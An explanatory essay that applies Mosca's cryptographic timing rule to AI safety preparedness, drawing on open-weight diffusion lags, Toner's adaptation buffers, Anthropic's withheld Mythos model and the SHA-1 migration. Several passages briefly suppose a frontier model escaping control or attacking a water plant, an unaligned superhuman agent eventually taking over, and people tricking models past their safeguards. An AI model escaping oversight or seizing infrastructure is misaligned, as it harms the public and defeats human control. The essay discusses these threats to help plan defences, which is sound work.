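# Comparing the time needed to put AI safety measures in place with the time until dangerous AI capabilities arrive

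## What does the cryptographers' timing rule say?

An AI safety measure is any safeguard, security upgrade, law or social defence meant to reduce harm from an AI capability. These measures take time to put in place, and some need new equipment, trained staff or legislation. Dangerous capabilities also take time to arrive, and the people preparing for them do not set the schedule. Whether a measure is ready when it is needed depends on how the two times compare and on when the work begins.

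Cryptographers, who design and break codes, have faced a similar problem for decades. Codes weaken as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks, while the banks, browsers, phones and government offices that depend on them change slowly. Since 2013 cryptographers have had a short rule for judging when people must start replacing a code. It compares how long secrets must stay safe, how long the replacement takes, and how long remains until somebody can break the code.

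### The codes and the threat to them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of a secret number, the key, can read it. In symmetric encryption the sender and receiver use the same key, so they first need a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography removes that need by giving each person two mathematically related keys: a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that person, and a private key, the only one that can decrypt it. The best-known public-key code is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers typically use a public-key method to agree on a shared key, then switch to a faster symmetric code, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for the rest of the conversation. An eavesdropper who can break the public-key step can therefore read the whole conversation,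 however strong the symmetric code is.

RSA relies on multiplication being easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply the prime numbers 53 and 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes some searching, and the search becomes hopeless when the product has hundreds of digits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal government's cryptographic standards, estimates in its explainer *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* that an ordinary computer would need billions of years to factor a large enough number.

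Public and private keys also make digital signatures possible. The owner of a private key uses it to sign a file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A phone runs this check before it installs an update, to confirm that the update came from the manufacturer. Somebody who worked out the manufacturer's private key could sign malware, and the phone would accept it.

Signing a long file directly would be slow, so software first runs the file through a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short string of bits called a hash, and then signs the hash. Two different files with the same hash are a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than possible hashes, but with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find one. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists this property, collision resistance, among those an approved function should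 have, and NIST (2009) requires it for digital signatures. Without it, an attacker could prepare a harmless contract and a damaging one with the same hash, ask someone to sign the harmless one, and then attach the signature to the other.

The strength of a code is the amount of work needed to break it, which NIST expresses in bits. A strength of 80 bits means about 2^80 operations, and every extra bit doubles the work. For a good symmetric code, the strength roughly equals the length of the key, because an attacker can do little better than try every key. RSA keys must be much longer for the same strength, because an attacker can break them by factoring, which is far quicker than trying every key. *Quantum Safe Cryptography and Security* (Campagna, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a white paper for the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), puts a 1024-bit RSA key at 80 bits of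 strength and a 2048-bit key at 112, so the longer key takes about four billion times as much work to break. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient.

Against ordinary computers, a longer key protects data for longer. It would not protect public-key codes against a large quantum computer. Such a machine stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to use this to factor large numbers quickly. His method finds a repeating pattern in the arithmetic of the number and works out the factors from it, rather than testing candidates one by one. It also solves the discrete logarithm problem, on which most other public-key codes in wide use depend. In their table of key strengths, Campagna and colleagues give RSA zero bits of security against a quantum computer at both key lengths. AES with a 128-bit key drops to 64 bits,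 and doubling the key length brings it back to 128.

Doubling an RSA key does not work as well. The number of error-corrected qubits an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the key's length, while each doubling makes the code about eight times slower for its legitimate users. If the length of key a quantum computer could break doubled every two years, as Campagna and colleagues suppose for illustration, the code would soon be too slow to use. Defenders therefore need codes based on different mathematics. Post-quantum cryptography consists of codes that run on ordinary computers and that their designers expect to resist quantum ones.

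No quantum computer of the required size exists. In NIST's 2026 interview *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, agency cryptographer Andrew Regenscheid described present quantum computers as much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography. The timing rule is a way to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Mosca's three durations

Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the Institute for Quantum Computing at the University of Waterloo, presented the rule in September 2013 at an ETSI workshop in Sophia Antipolis, France. The usual reference is *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015), a short paper based on a conference talk. It defines three quantities, all in years.

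The first, x, is the security shelf life, or how long the information must stay safe. It can be zero for a system that needs only real-time security, such as one that checks a password and has no further use for the exchange, because breaking the code a year later does no harm. In an intermediate example from Campagna and colleagues, a credit card number that leaks after five years probably does no harm because the bank will have issued a new card, but personal identity details could still be useful to a thief. Military secrets may need protection for even longer.

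The migration time, y, is how long it takes to replace the vulnerable code with a safe one everywhere it matters. In Mosca's examples, y ranges from close to zero, where a single vendor controls the software and can update it automatically, to 15 years or more, where many parties must first agree on a standard, then build it into their products and install them. NIST's explainer puts the time from a new standard to its full use at 10 to 20 years. Mosca (2016) pointed out in *The quantum threat to cryptography*, a set of lecture slides, that defenders can do more about y than about the other two durations. In *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, Mosca (2017) added that rushing the migration would be expensive and disruptive and would leave flaws in the new systems.

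Mosca calls z the collapse time; a more general name is the threat arrival time. It runs from now until an attacker can break the code by any method. Most people have a large quantum computer in mind, but a faster way of factoring on ordinary computers would also count. The period ends when the attacker gains this ability, even if the attacker keeps it secret.

The rule is that there is a problem today if x + y is greater than z.

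### Why the problem starts before the break

The rule adds the shelf life to the migration time because an attacker can copy encrypted traffic now, keep it, and read it once the means exist. Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Even if the new code is in place a year before anyone can break the old one, it doesn't protect traffic that was copied before the change. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) divides the attack into harvesting, storage and decryption, and points out that harvesting requires only access to the network, not the ability to break the code.

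The last message sent under the old code goes out just before the migration ends, y years from now. It must stay secret for x years after that, until x + y years from now. The attacker can read it from year z, so if z is less than x + y, the attacker can read it while it still needs to be secret. The same is true of every message sent under the old code later than z − x years from now. Older messages will no longer need to be secret when the attacker breaks the code.

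Two formulas follow from this:

- latest safe start = z − x − y years from now
- shortfall = x + y − z years

They are the same quantity with opposite signs. A positive start date is the time left before work must begin, and a negative one means the date has passed. The lead time, x + y, is how long before the threat arrives the work has to begin.

The calculation can also be reversed to find how fast a migration has to be. *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015), an article for information-security professionals, gives the example of an organisation that needs five years of confidentiality and expects the threat in 15 years, so it has to finish its migration in under 10. Brian LaMacchia, then head of security and cryptography at Microsoft, did a similar calculation in public in 2016. He worked backwards from his colleagues' estimate that a quantum computer would arrive around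 2030 and concluded, "And I'm out of time," according to *The 4th ETSI/IQC Workshop on Quantum Safe Cryptography, Toronto* (2016), an account by the Canadian training programme CryptoWorks21.

### Exposed secrets and collapsing systems

A worse failure occurs when y alone is greater than z. The old code breaks before organisations have finished replacing it. Mosca's example in the same article is an organisation that needs 11 years to change its systems when quantum computers are 10 years away. An attacker can then read new messages as people send them, as well as old ones, and can forge signatures, so that computers can no longer tell a genuine update or bank from a false one. In his slides, Mosca describes this as a collapse "with no quick fix".

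When x + y exceeds z but y does not, the damage is narrower. The systems keep working because the new code was in place in time, but the defenders lose the secrecy of some stored traffic. Data with a short shelf life is unaffected. So are most signatures, since forging one is useful only while somebody still relies on the old code to check it. For signatures, x is usually near zero, so the damage depends on whether y exceeds z.

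The two failures can lie close together, as in an example using Mosca's estimates. In 2015 he estimated a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break 2048-bit RSA by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Taking the later date gives z = 16. Suppose an organisation's records must stay secret for 10 years (x) and migration in its industry takes 15 years (y). Then x + y is 25 and the shortfall is 9 years, so the latest safe start was in 2006, 9 years before Mosca made his estimate.

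An organisation that began migrating in 2015 would finish in 2030, one year before the break, and its systems would keep running. But a record sent in 2022 has to stay secret until 2032, and an attacker who kept a copy can read it in 2031. Everything sent from 2021 until the migration ends in 2030 is exposed, which is nine years of traffic. The exposure is longest for the last records, which become readable nine years too early.

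With the one-in-seven date, 2026, z falls to 11 years. The shortfall grows to 14 years, and y now exceeds z, so the organisation would depend for four years on a code that others could break. A five-year difference in a forecast about a machine nobody had built therefore determines whether the organisation faces a leak or a collapse. Mosca had some interest in the answer, because in 2015 he co-founded a company, evolutionQ, to help organisations make the change. But the arithmetic works with any forecast, so readers can substitute their own z.

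A faster migration is not always enough. If the records had to stay secret for 20 years instead of 10, the shortfall would be 4 years even if y were zero, because copies an attacker made before 2015 would still be sensitive in 2031. Campagna and colleagues were referring to such cases when they warned that the time for an orderly change might already have passed for data with a shelf life of decades.

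### Why "theorem" is a loose name

Many people call the rule Mosca's theorem, though Mosca's slides put the word "theorem" in quotation marks. The statement there ends with "then worry", which is advice and cannot be proved. The subtraction above can be proved, and it shows whether an organisation can keep a promise of x years' secrecy, given the three durations. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) therefore classes the rule as a feasibility constraint. The rule does not measure how much harm a broken promise would do or show which system to fix first. A comfortable result also does not mean that the data are safe, since a thief can steal a key without breaking any code.

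The inputs are hard to estimate, especially z, the time until the threat arrives. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) points out that the inequality requires this estimate but does not provide it. It has to come from another source, such as a survey of experts. The rule also treats each estimate as a single number. Mosca's forecast was a spread of dates, and choosing the middle one means accepting an even chance that the break comes sooner. Using a single y, the migration time, also hides differences between systems. In *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) contrast web connections, where keys are short-lived and the two computers negotiate which code to use, with the signing of device firmware, where a key may have to last more than a decade. An organisation with both has at least two migration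 times and needs a separate calculation for each.

The rule also assumes that the code is secure until year z and worthless afterwards. Real codes tend to fail gradually. Shorter keys are broken before longer ones, and the first quantum computer able to break RSA might need days for each key, so its owner would have to choose targets. A medical record of no interest to a government might stay private for years after z, while a diplomatic cable might be read within a week. For most data, then, the rule errs on the side of caution. That does little harm if the organisation has to migrate anyway, but a lot if it makes the organisation rush.

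Finally, the migration time, y, has a definite length only if there is something to migrate to. When Mosca wrote his paper, there was no post-quantum standard, and he conceded in his slides the following year that researchers had done little to test the candidate codes against quantum attack. NIST opened its search in 2016, received 69 eligible proposals, and published its first finished standards in 2024, after outside cryptographers had found weaknesses in some of the candidates. A migration time of 15 years, counted from 2015, had to include this whole search before most organisations could install anything. Such research has no guaranteed end date, and if it had failed, organisations could not have completed the migration however much time they allowed.

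## How is the rule restated for AI safety?

No published work appears to apply Mosca's rule to AI safety by name. The closest match is an inequality in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which compares the usual interval between important changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. If the interval is shorter, people are still dealing with one change when the next arrives. Suppose a change comes every 6 months and each response takes 12. If separate teams can work in parallel, they finish each response 12 months after the change it addresses. If a single agency must handle the changes one at a time, the delay grows to 18 months for the second change and 24 for the third. The paper cautions that the inequality does not prove existing safeguards inadequate. They may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold a model back until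 better controls are ready.

Mosca's rule is more specific, because it compares the time one protection takes with the time until one threat arrives. An AI version can combine it with existing work on how AI capabilities spread and how societies prepare for them. The three quantities then become:

- **Migration time (y):** the time from the decision to adopt a safety measure until it is working where people need it.
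- **Threat arrival time (z):** the time from now until a dangerous capability is in the hands of whoever the measure should stop.
- **Shelf life (x):** the time for which something released today stays exploitable, such as a model that strangers have downloaded and its developer cannot recall.

The test is still whether x + y is greater than z, or simply whether y is greater than z when x is zero.

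### What people would have to put in place

A cryptographic migration replaces one code with another, so engineers know roughly what they have to install, but most AI risks have no single fix. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to list the possible measures. It traces a harm through five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm results, and wider damage follows. Some measures act on the first two stages by changing what the AI can do or who can get it, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or releasing it gradually. The others take the AI and its spread as given and change the rest of society. The paper calls this adaptation and divides it into avoiding, defending and remedying.

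The paper illustrates the division with spear phishing, in which a criminal writes emails tailored to trick particular employees. A language model could automate this work. A company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot the emails and by limiting who can open sensitive files. As a remedy for a break-in, it can keep false documents among the real ones, which makes the stolen material less useful. The paper applies the same scheme to three larger risks, but doesn't claim that these are the most likely risks or that the measures are the best ones.

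| Risk | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-generated media | Criminalise interference; check that social media accounts belong to people | Run public awareness campaigns; record where images come from; detect AI content | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
| Terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure | Agree internationally to prosecute attackers; detect intrusions sooner | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share information about attacks | Install backup systems; plan rapid repairs; compensate victims |
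| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles; share incident reports |

Each of these measures has its own migration time, y, which covers only part of the work. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, then puts it into practice and checks that it works. The first two steps come before the decision that starts y, so a slow assessment uses up time before installation begins. The third step can also stall if the people involved understand the problem differently, institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

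The deadline is also stricter for some measures than for others. A tool that blocks attacks has to be ready when the attackers are, but a plan for restarting the power grid is still useful if engineers finish it after z and before the first successful attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, separates measures that reduce a shock beforehand from those that keep essential services running during it, restore them afterwards, or make society less vulnerable to the next one. A measure meant to reduce a shock can't do so once the shock has happened, but one that prepares society for the next shock loses only some of its value by being late.

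How dangerous a model is to a society also depends on the safety measures already in place there. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this in its definition of a risk threshold for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A release crosses the threshold when the exposure it creates outpaces what the receiving society can absorb. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in one country and below it in another.

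### Two arrival dates

In cryptography, z ends when the first attacker can break the code. In AI, the date depends on whom the measure should stop. A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time. If the worry is that such a model will escape human control, or that an employee will misuse it inside the laboratory, the danger begins as soon as the model has the capability. Nobody outside needs access to it. Criminals and terrorists usually have to wait until the capability spreads, and this wait is the diffusion lag. So there are two values of z:

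z(wide) = z(frontier) + lag

Suppose a frontier model able to seize control of a water plant's computers unaided is 6 months away. Suppose also that the lag is 8 months, which is about how far open-weight models have trailed the frontier according to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026). Then z(frontier) is 6 months and z(wide) is 14. Water utilities start today on manual backups that let staff run the plants without computers, and the work takes 12 months. The backups are ready 2 months before a criminal can download such a model, but 6 months too late for a frontier model that escapes control or an employee who turns an unreleased one on the plants.

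The 8-month figure assumes that outsiders wait for an open-weight model, but they may get the capability sooner. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, so a capability may reach outsiders on the day a developer starts selling access to it. People may also leak or steal a model's parameters. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. If thieves took the water-plant model one month after its completion, their z would be 7 months and the backups would come 5 months too late to stop them, though still in time for attackers who had to wait for an open-weight model. A single lag therefore averages over attackers with very different resources.

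For loss of control, even z(frontier) may be too late a deadline. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes a developer that has safely confined a superhuman AI agent but does not know how to align it, or make it pursue what people intend. Rival developers are about to build their own, and the developer has no time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might still be years away, but nobody can prevent it already at this point. A measure against such a takeover has to be ready while it can still change the outcome, which may be well before anything visibly goes wrong.

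The gradual loss of control in the table would happen more slowly, since it depends on companies and governments handing decisions to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes one case in which the lag could also help against a sudden takeover. In this case, the leading companies have aligned their own models, and the danger comes from open-weight models about six months behind. The aligned models could spend those months warning people and preparing defences. But the post says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the companies would have to solve that problem by the time their own models become dangerous in order to benefit from the lag.

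### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner considers how to use the time before outsiders get a capability. Toner is a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member. Her argument starts from the fact that training the best model in the world costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of performance costs less. Bernardi and colleagues give an early example of falling costs. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

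A government can therefore monitor frontier AI development by concentrating on a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to keep a fixed capability out of the wrong hands, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up on ordinary farms, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

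She argues that such restrictions can delay z(wide), but not indefinitely. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. She wants society to use this time to prepare defences, for example by teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will face, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

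Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to slow the spread of a new capability, which adds to the lag. Developers do this when they keep their best models private, and open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to predict the capability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Better forecasting lets the work begin sooner but does not change z.

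Whether the water utilities finish in time depends on when they start. If they begin today, they finish 2 months before criminals get the model in month 14. If they begin in 2 months, when a convincing forecast comes, they finish in month 14. If they wait until a frontier model demonstrates the capability in month 6, as they would under an if-then policy tied to test results, they finish in month 18, 4 months late. Developers could make up the difference by holding back open-weight equivalents for another 4 months, if they all agreed to.

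Toner does not claim that this will be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no lag to use. She excludes AI takeover from the argument. Societies have long dealt with criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

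In Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview from the same year, Toner compares y and z almost directly. She says a "disaffected teenager in the basement" could use a newly released model for an attack long before thousands of infrastructure operators had worked through their old software. Even if AI favours defenders in the end, she expects a dangerous transition period first. In the rule's terms, that period lasts from z(wide) until the defences are in place, so if the work begins today, its length is the shortfall, y − z(wide).

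### The case for restricting access

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They fear that the spread of AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists would let small groups cause catastrophes. Under their nonproliferation programme, governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would guard the parameters of dangerous models against theft, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers.

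They favour restriction because they expect attackers to keep the advantage. Operators of critical infrastructure are slow to install security updates ("patch lag"), and defences against a new disease take far longer to develop than the disease takes to spread. In other words, y is long and hard to shorten, so governments should work on z. Toner read the proposal as an attempt to prevent the spread of dangerous AI capabilities indefinitely. But the version of 14 April 2025 describes nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution" and values it partly for the time it gives society to become more resilient.

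The disagreement is therefore smaller than the title of Toner's essay implies. She accepts that each of the three parts may have a place in a wider strategy. She thinks export controls on chips could limit who trains frontier models, though they would not stop a person with eight graphics processors in a basement. The remaining dispute is over how long governments should keep restricting a capability once it has become cheap, and how much intrusion those restrictions would justify.

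The argument for restriction is strongest in biology. In a 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic worried that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, giving attackers a strong advantage. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones, but its concern matches Hendrycks and colleagues' point about slow biological defences.

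The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose restriction more firmly than Toner does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough in cheaper training could remove. They would rather spread defences across society, and they cite software security as a precedent. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and these tools became standard equipment for defenders even though anyone could download them.

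The precedent is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The defences came late, and society absorbed the damage, but it may not be able to absorb the damage from a pandemic. They also concede that resilience needs many more participants than nonproliferation does, including legislators, agencies and local operators, and that the US federal government is poor at organising such work.

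This concession is awkward for their position because it means y may be years long, while restrictions add only months to z. If the utilities needed 36 months for their backups, they would be 22 months late for z(wide), and a 4-month delay in open-weight releases would reduce that to 18. The delay would still let more plants finish before the first attacks. But restrictions can close the gap completely only when the defences are nearly ready, so there is a stronger case for starting slower measures before the argument about access is settled.

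### A buffer in practice

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer in 2026. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for public release. According to Just Security, the company gave about 50 industry partners access through what it called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who had proposed something similar the year before, support the approach but list its drawbacks. Holding a model back delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They also warn that defenders can waste the time the delay gives them. They compare this to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been vaccinated and the vaccines were weaker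 than Western ones. Hospitals, ports and water utilities often lack the staff to use a powerful model even if they have access to one. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to choose which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them.

The warning proved correct in the first months. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) found that Mythos and other new models had sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. Finding flaws faster can make matters worse in the short run, since each discovery adds to the backlog of repairs.

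The buffer may have been shrinking faster than the 8-month trend suggests. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Writing less than 12 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Uren (2026) inferred in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer thought powerful hacking abilities could be confined to well-meaning users. Twelve weeks is long enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but a water utility that has to test every change before touching a running plant could easily need longer for a single patch.

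## How long did it take to stop using SHA-1?

SHA-1 is a hash function with a 160-bit output. NIST made it a federal standard in 1995, and it was the usual choice worldwide for nearly two decades. Cryptographers announced a serious attack on it in 2005, the main web browsers stopped accepting it in 2017, and the US government plans to withdraw it completely at the end of 2030. As a guide to how long migrations take, SHA-1 can therefore give anything from under 3 years to nearly 26, depending on which events are chosen as the start and finish.

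### The first attack and a missed deadline

SHA-1's most visible use was in the certificates that identify websites. A certificate states that a public key belongs to a particular site. A company called a certificate authority checks this, hashes the certificate and signs the hash, and browsers accept the result because they trust the authority. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) explains how a collision could defeat this system. An attacker prepares two certificates with the same hash, one ordinary and one that lets its holder act as an authority, and gets a real authority to sign the ordinary one. The signature is also valid for the other certificate, so the attacker can issue certificates for any website. Authorities can make this harder by adding unpredictable numbers to each certificate before signing it.

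A 160-bit hash such as SHA-1 has 2^160 possible values, but finding a collision by brute force takes only about 2^80 attempts, because any two files with the same hash count as a collision. In early 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needed about 2^69 attempts, roughly 2,000 times fewer. It still took too much computation for anyone to try in public. The security writer Bruce Schneier called it "just on the far edge of feasibility" at the time, according to TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA-1 collision attack* (2017).

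A replacement already existed, a family of hash functions called SHA-2, so nobody had to wait for research. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical and to use only SHA-2 for signatures after 2010 (NIST, 2022). NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, which meant advising people to stop using it, but didn't ban it for new signatures until the end of 2013, three years after the original deadline (*Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions*, NIST, 2017).

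Even then the ban had little immediate effect. On 23 January 2014, three weeks after the ban began, NIST's own website received a new certificate signed with SHA-1. NIST replaced it the day after Netcraft reported the lapse. Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance site, also received a new SHA-1 certificate that month. In February 2014, nine years after the attack, Netcraft's survey found SHA-1 on more than 98% of certificates in use on the web, and on more than 92% of those issued since the start of the year.

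### Browser makers set a date

NIST's rules bind federal agencies, but a browser maker has more power over websites because it can program the browser to reject their certificates. In November 2013 Microsoft gave three years' notice that it would reject SHA-1 certificates. According to Entrust's *Google is sun setting SHA-1 in upcoming Chrome releases* (2014), certificate authorities had to stop issuing them by 1 January 2016, and Windows would stop accepting them a year later. InfoQ (2013) reported that Microsoft would review these dates in mid-2015 and take into account how many old systems and embedded devices could not switch.

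Google followed on 5 September 2014 with a plan that penalised some sites almost immediately. According to the Chromium Blog post *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), the first Chrome release affected would put a yellow triangle on the padlock of any site whose SHA-1 certificate was valid into 2017. Two releases later, in early 2015, the same site would get a red cross. Site owners with long-lasting certificates therefore had a reason to replace them two years before the cut-off. Google's engineers wanted websites to stop using SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack. They had seen attacks on an older hash function, MD5, go from theoretical to practical, and when Chrome stopped accepting MD5, some schools and businesses found that their network software still depended on it.

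In October 2015 researchers estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. At the time, the security company Symantec was asking the industry's standards group, the CA/Browser Forum, to allow another year of SHA-1 certificates for "a very small number of very large enterprise customers". Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using "insecure" SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) reports that Symantec withdrew the proposal on 12 October. Microsoft said in its *SHA-1 Deprecation Update* (2015) that it might bring its own block on SHA-1 forward to June 2016.

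Others worried that the change would cut off people with old phones and computers, which could not read SHA-2 certificates and so would be unable to open secure sites. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, raised the problem in a post subtitled "No Browser Left Behind" (Prince, in *SHA-1 Deprecation*). That December, Cloudflare and Facebook asked browser makers to let authorities keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for older browsers only, according to Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error for sites using digital certificates*.

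Certificate authorities mostly stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on schedule in January 2016. One of them, WoSign, backdated certificates to evade the ban, and Mozilla, Apple and Google responded by refusing to trust its new certificates, according to the PKI Consortium's industry review, *2017* (2017). The browsers then blocked SHA-1 one at a time. Google (2016) scheduled the change for Chrome 56, due around the end of January 2017. Firefox phased it in and reached all its users on 24 February, according to Mozilla (2017). Microsoft, which had set the first date and considered an earlier one, blocked SHA-1 in its browsers on 9 May, four months after its original deadline (Microsoft (2017)).

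### What the collisions allowed

On 23 February 2017, the day before Firefox finished phasing out SHA-1, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first public SHA-1 collision: two PDF files with different contents and the same hash. Google (2017) estimated that the attack took about nine quintillion (2^63) SHA-1 computations. The attack was more than 100,000 times faster than brute force. Its first phase would have taken one ordinary processor 6,500 years and its second would have taken one graphics card 110 years, so the team spread both over many machines.

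The two files had to begin identically, and the team had little control over the short stretch where they first differed. This method can produce a misleading pair of PDFs, but it is awkward for an attacker who needs two certificates with different names near the top. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different openings and computes endings that give both files the same hash. Leurent and Peyrin reported the first one for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* in January 2020.

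Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated an attack on PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email in which people vouch for one another's keys. They made two keys, one with a victim's name and one with an attacker's name and photograph, whose identity certificates had the same SHA-1 hash. The attacker can show the second key to somebody, prove their own identity, and get a legitimate signature on it, then copy that signature to the first key. Anybody who trusts the signer now accepts the first key as the victim's, and the attacker can use it to sign documents in the victim's name.

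The computation took 900 graphics cards two months. Leurent and Peyrin paid $75,000 to rent the cards and estimated that a repeat would cost only $45,000, because they had lost some time preparing and card prices had been high. A simple collision like the one in 2017 would now cost $11,000.

Neither attack lets someone forge a match for a document that another person has already signed, because the attacker has to create both files. This is why NIST could ban new SHA-1 signatures while still allowing agencies to check old ones. For websites, x was near zero, as it is for most signatures, so they needed to finish migrating before an attacker could make collisions.

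By that test, browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 at almost the same time as attackers became able to produce a collision. Chrome's cut-off came about four weeks before the public collision and Microsoft's about eleven weeks after it. But a public demonstration only shows the latest date at which the threat could have arrived. A government could have paid for a collision earlier without announcing it, and when researchers made the 2015 estimate, they already thought that a well-funded attacker could impersonate a site. If they were right, the browsers were more than a year late.

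### Counting the certificates

Several organisations measured how much of the web still used SHA-1, and their figures differ widely. Netcraft, an internet research company, surveys websites and counts the certificates it finds. Mozilla uses reports from Firefox about the sites people visit, so popular sites count for much more than obscure ones. Its figures appear in Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) and, for February 2017, in Softpedia's *Mozilla says goodbye to SHA-1 as deprecation plan reaches the end*. Venafi, a security company, scanned publicly visible sites, and Dark Reading's *As deadline looms, 35 percent of web sites still rely on SHA-1* (2016) and Infosecurity Magazine reported its results.

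| Date | Share using SHA-1 | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | over 98% | Certificates in Netcraft's survey |
| May 2015 | falls below SHA-2's share | Certificates in Netcraft's survey |
| May 2016 | 3.5% | Web use by Firefox users |
| October 2016 | 0.8% | Web use by Firefox users |
| November 2016 | 35% | 11 million sites in Venafi's scan |
| January 2017 | 1.0% | 13 million certificates in Netcraft's survey |
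| February 2017 | under 0.1% | Web traffic, according to Mozilla |
| February 2017 | over 20% | Certificates on separate internet addresses, from Venafi's scan of 33 million sites |

Venafi's 35% is more than forty times Mozilla's figure from the month before. Part of the gap arises because Mozilla's figure gives more weight to busy sites, most of which had already stopped using SHA-1. This doesn't explain why Venafi's figure is also far higher than Netcraft's, since neither survey weights sites by their visitors. Venafi probably counted many routers, office systems and abandoned servers whose certificates no browser would have trusted anyway. It also sells tools for managing certificates, so it had a commercial interest in a large number. Netcraft's two figures are the best guide to the pace because they come from the same survey. By its count, SHA-1's share fell from over 98% to 1% in 35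 months, after nine years in which almost nothing had happened.

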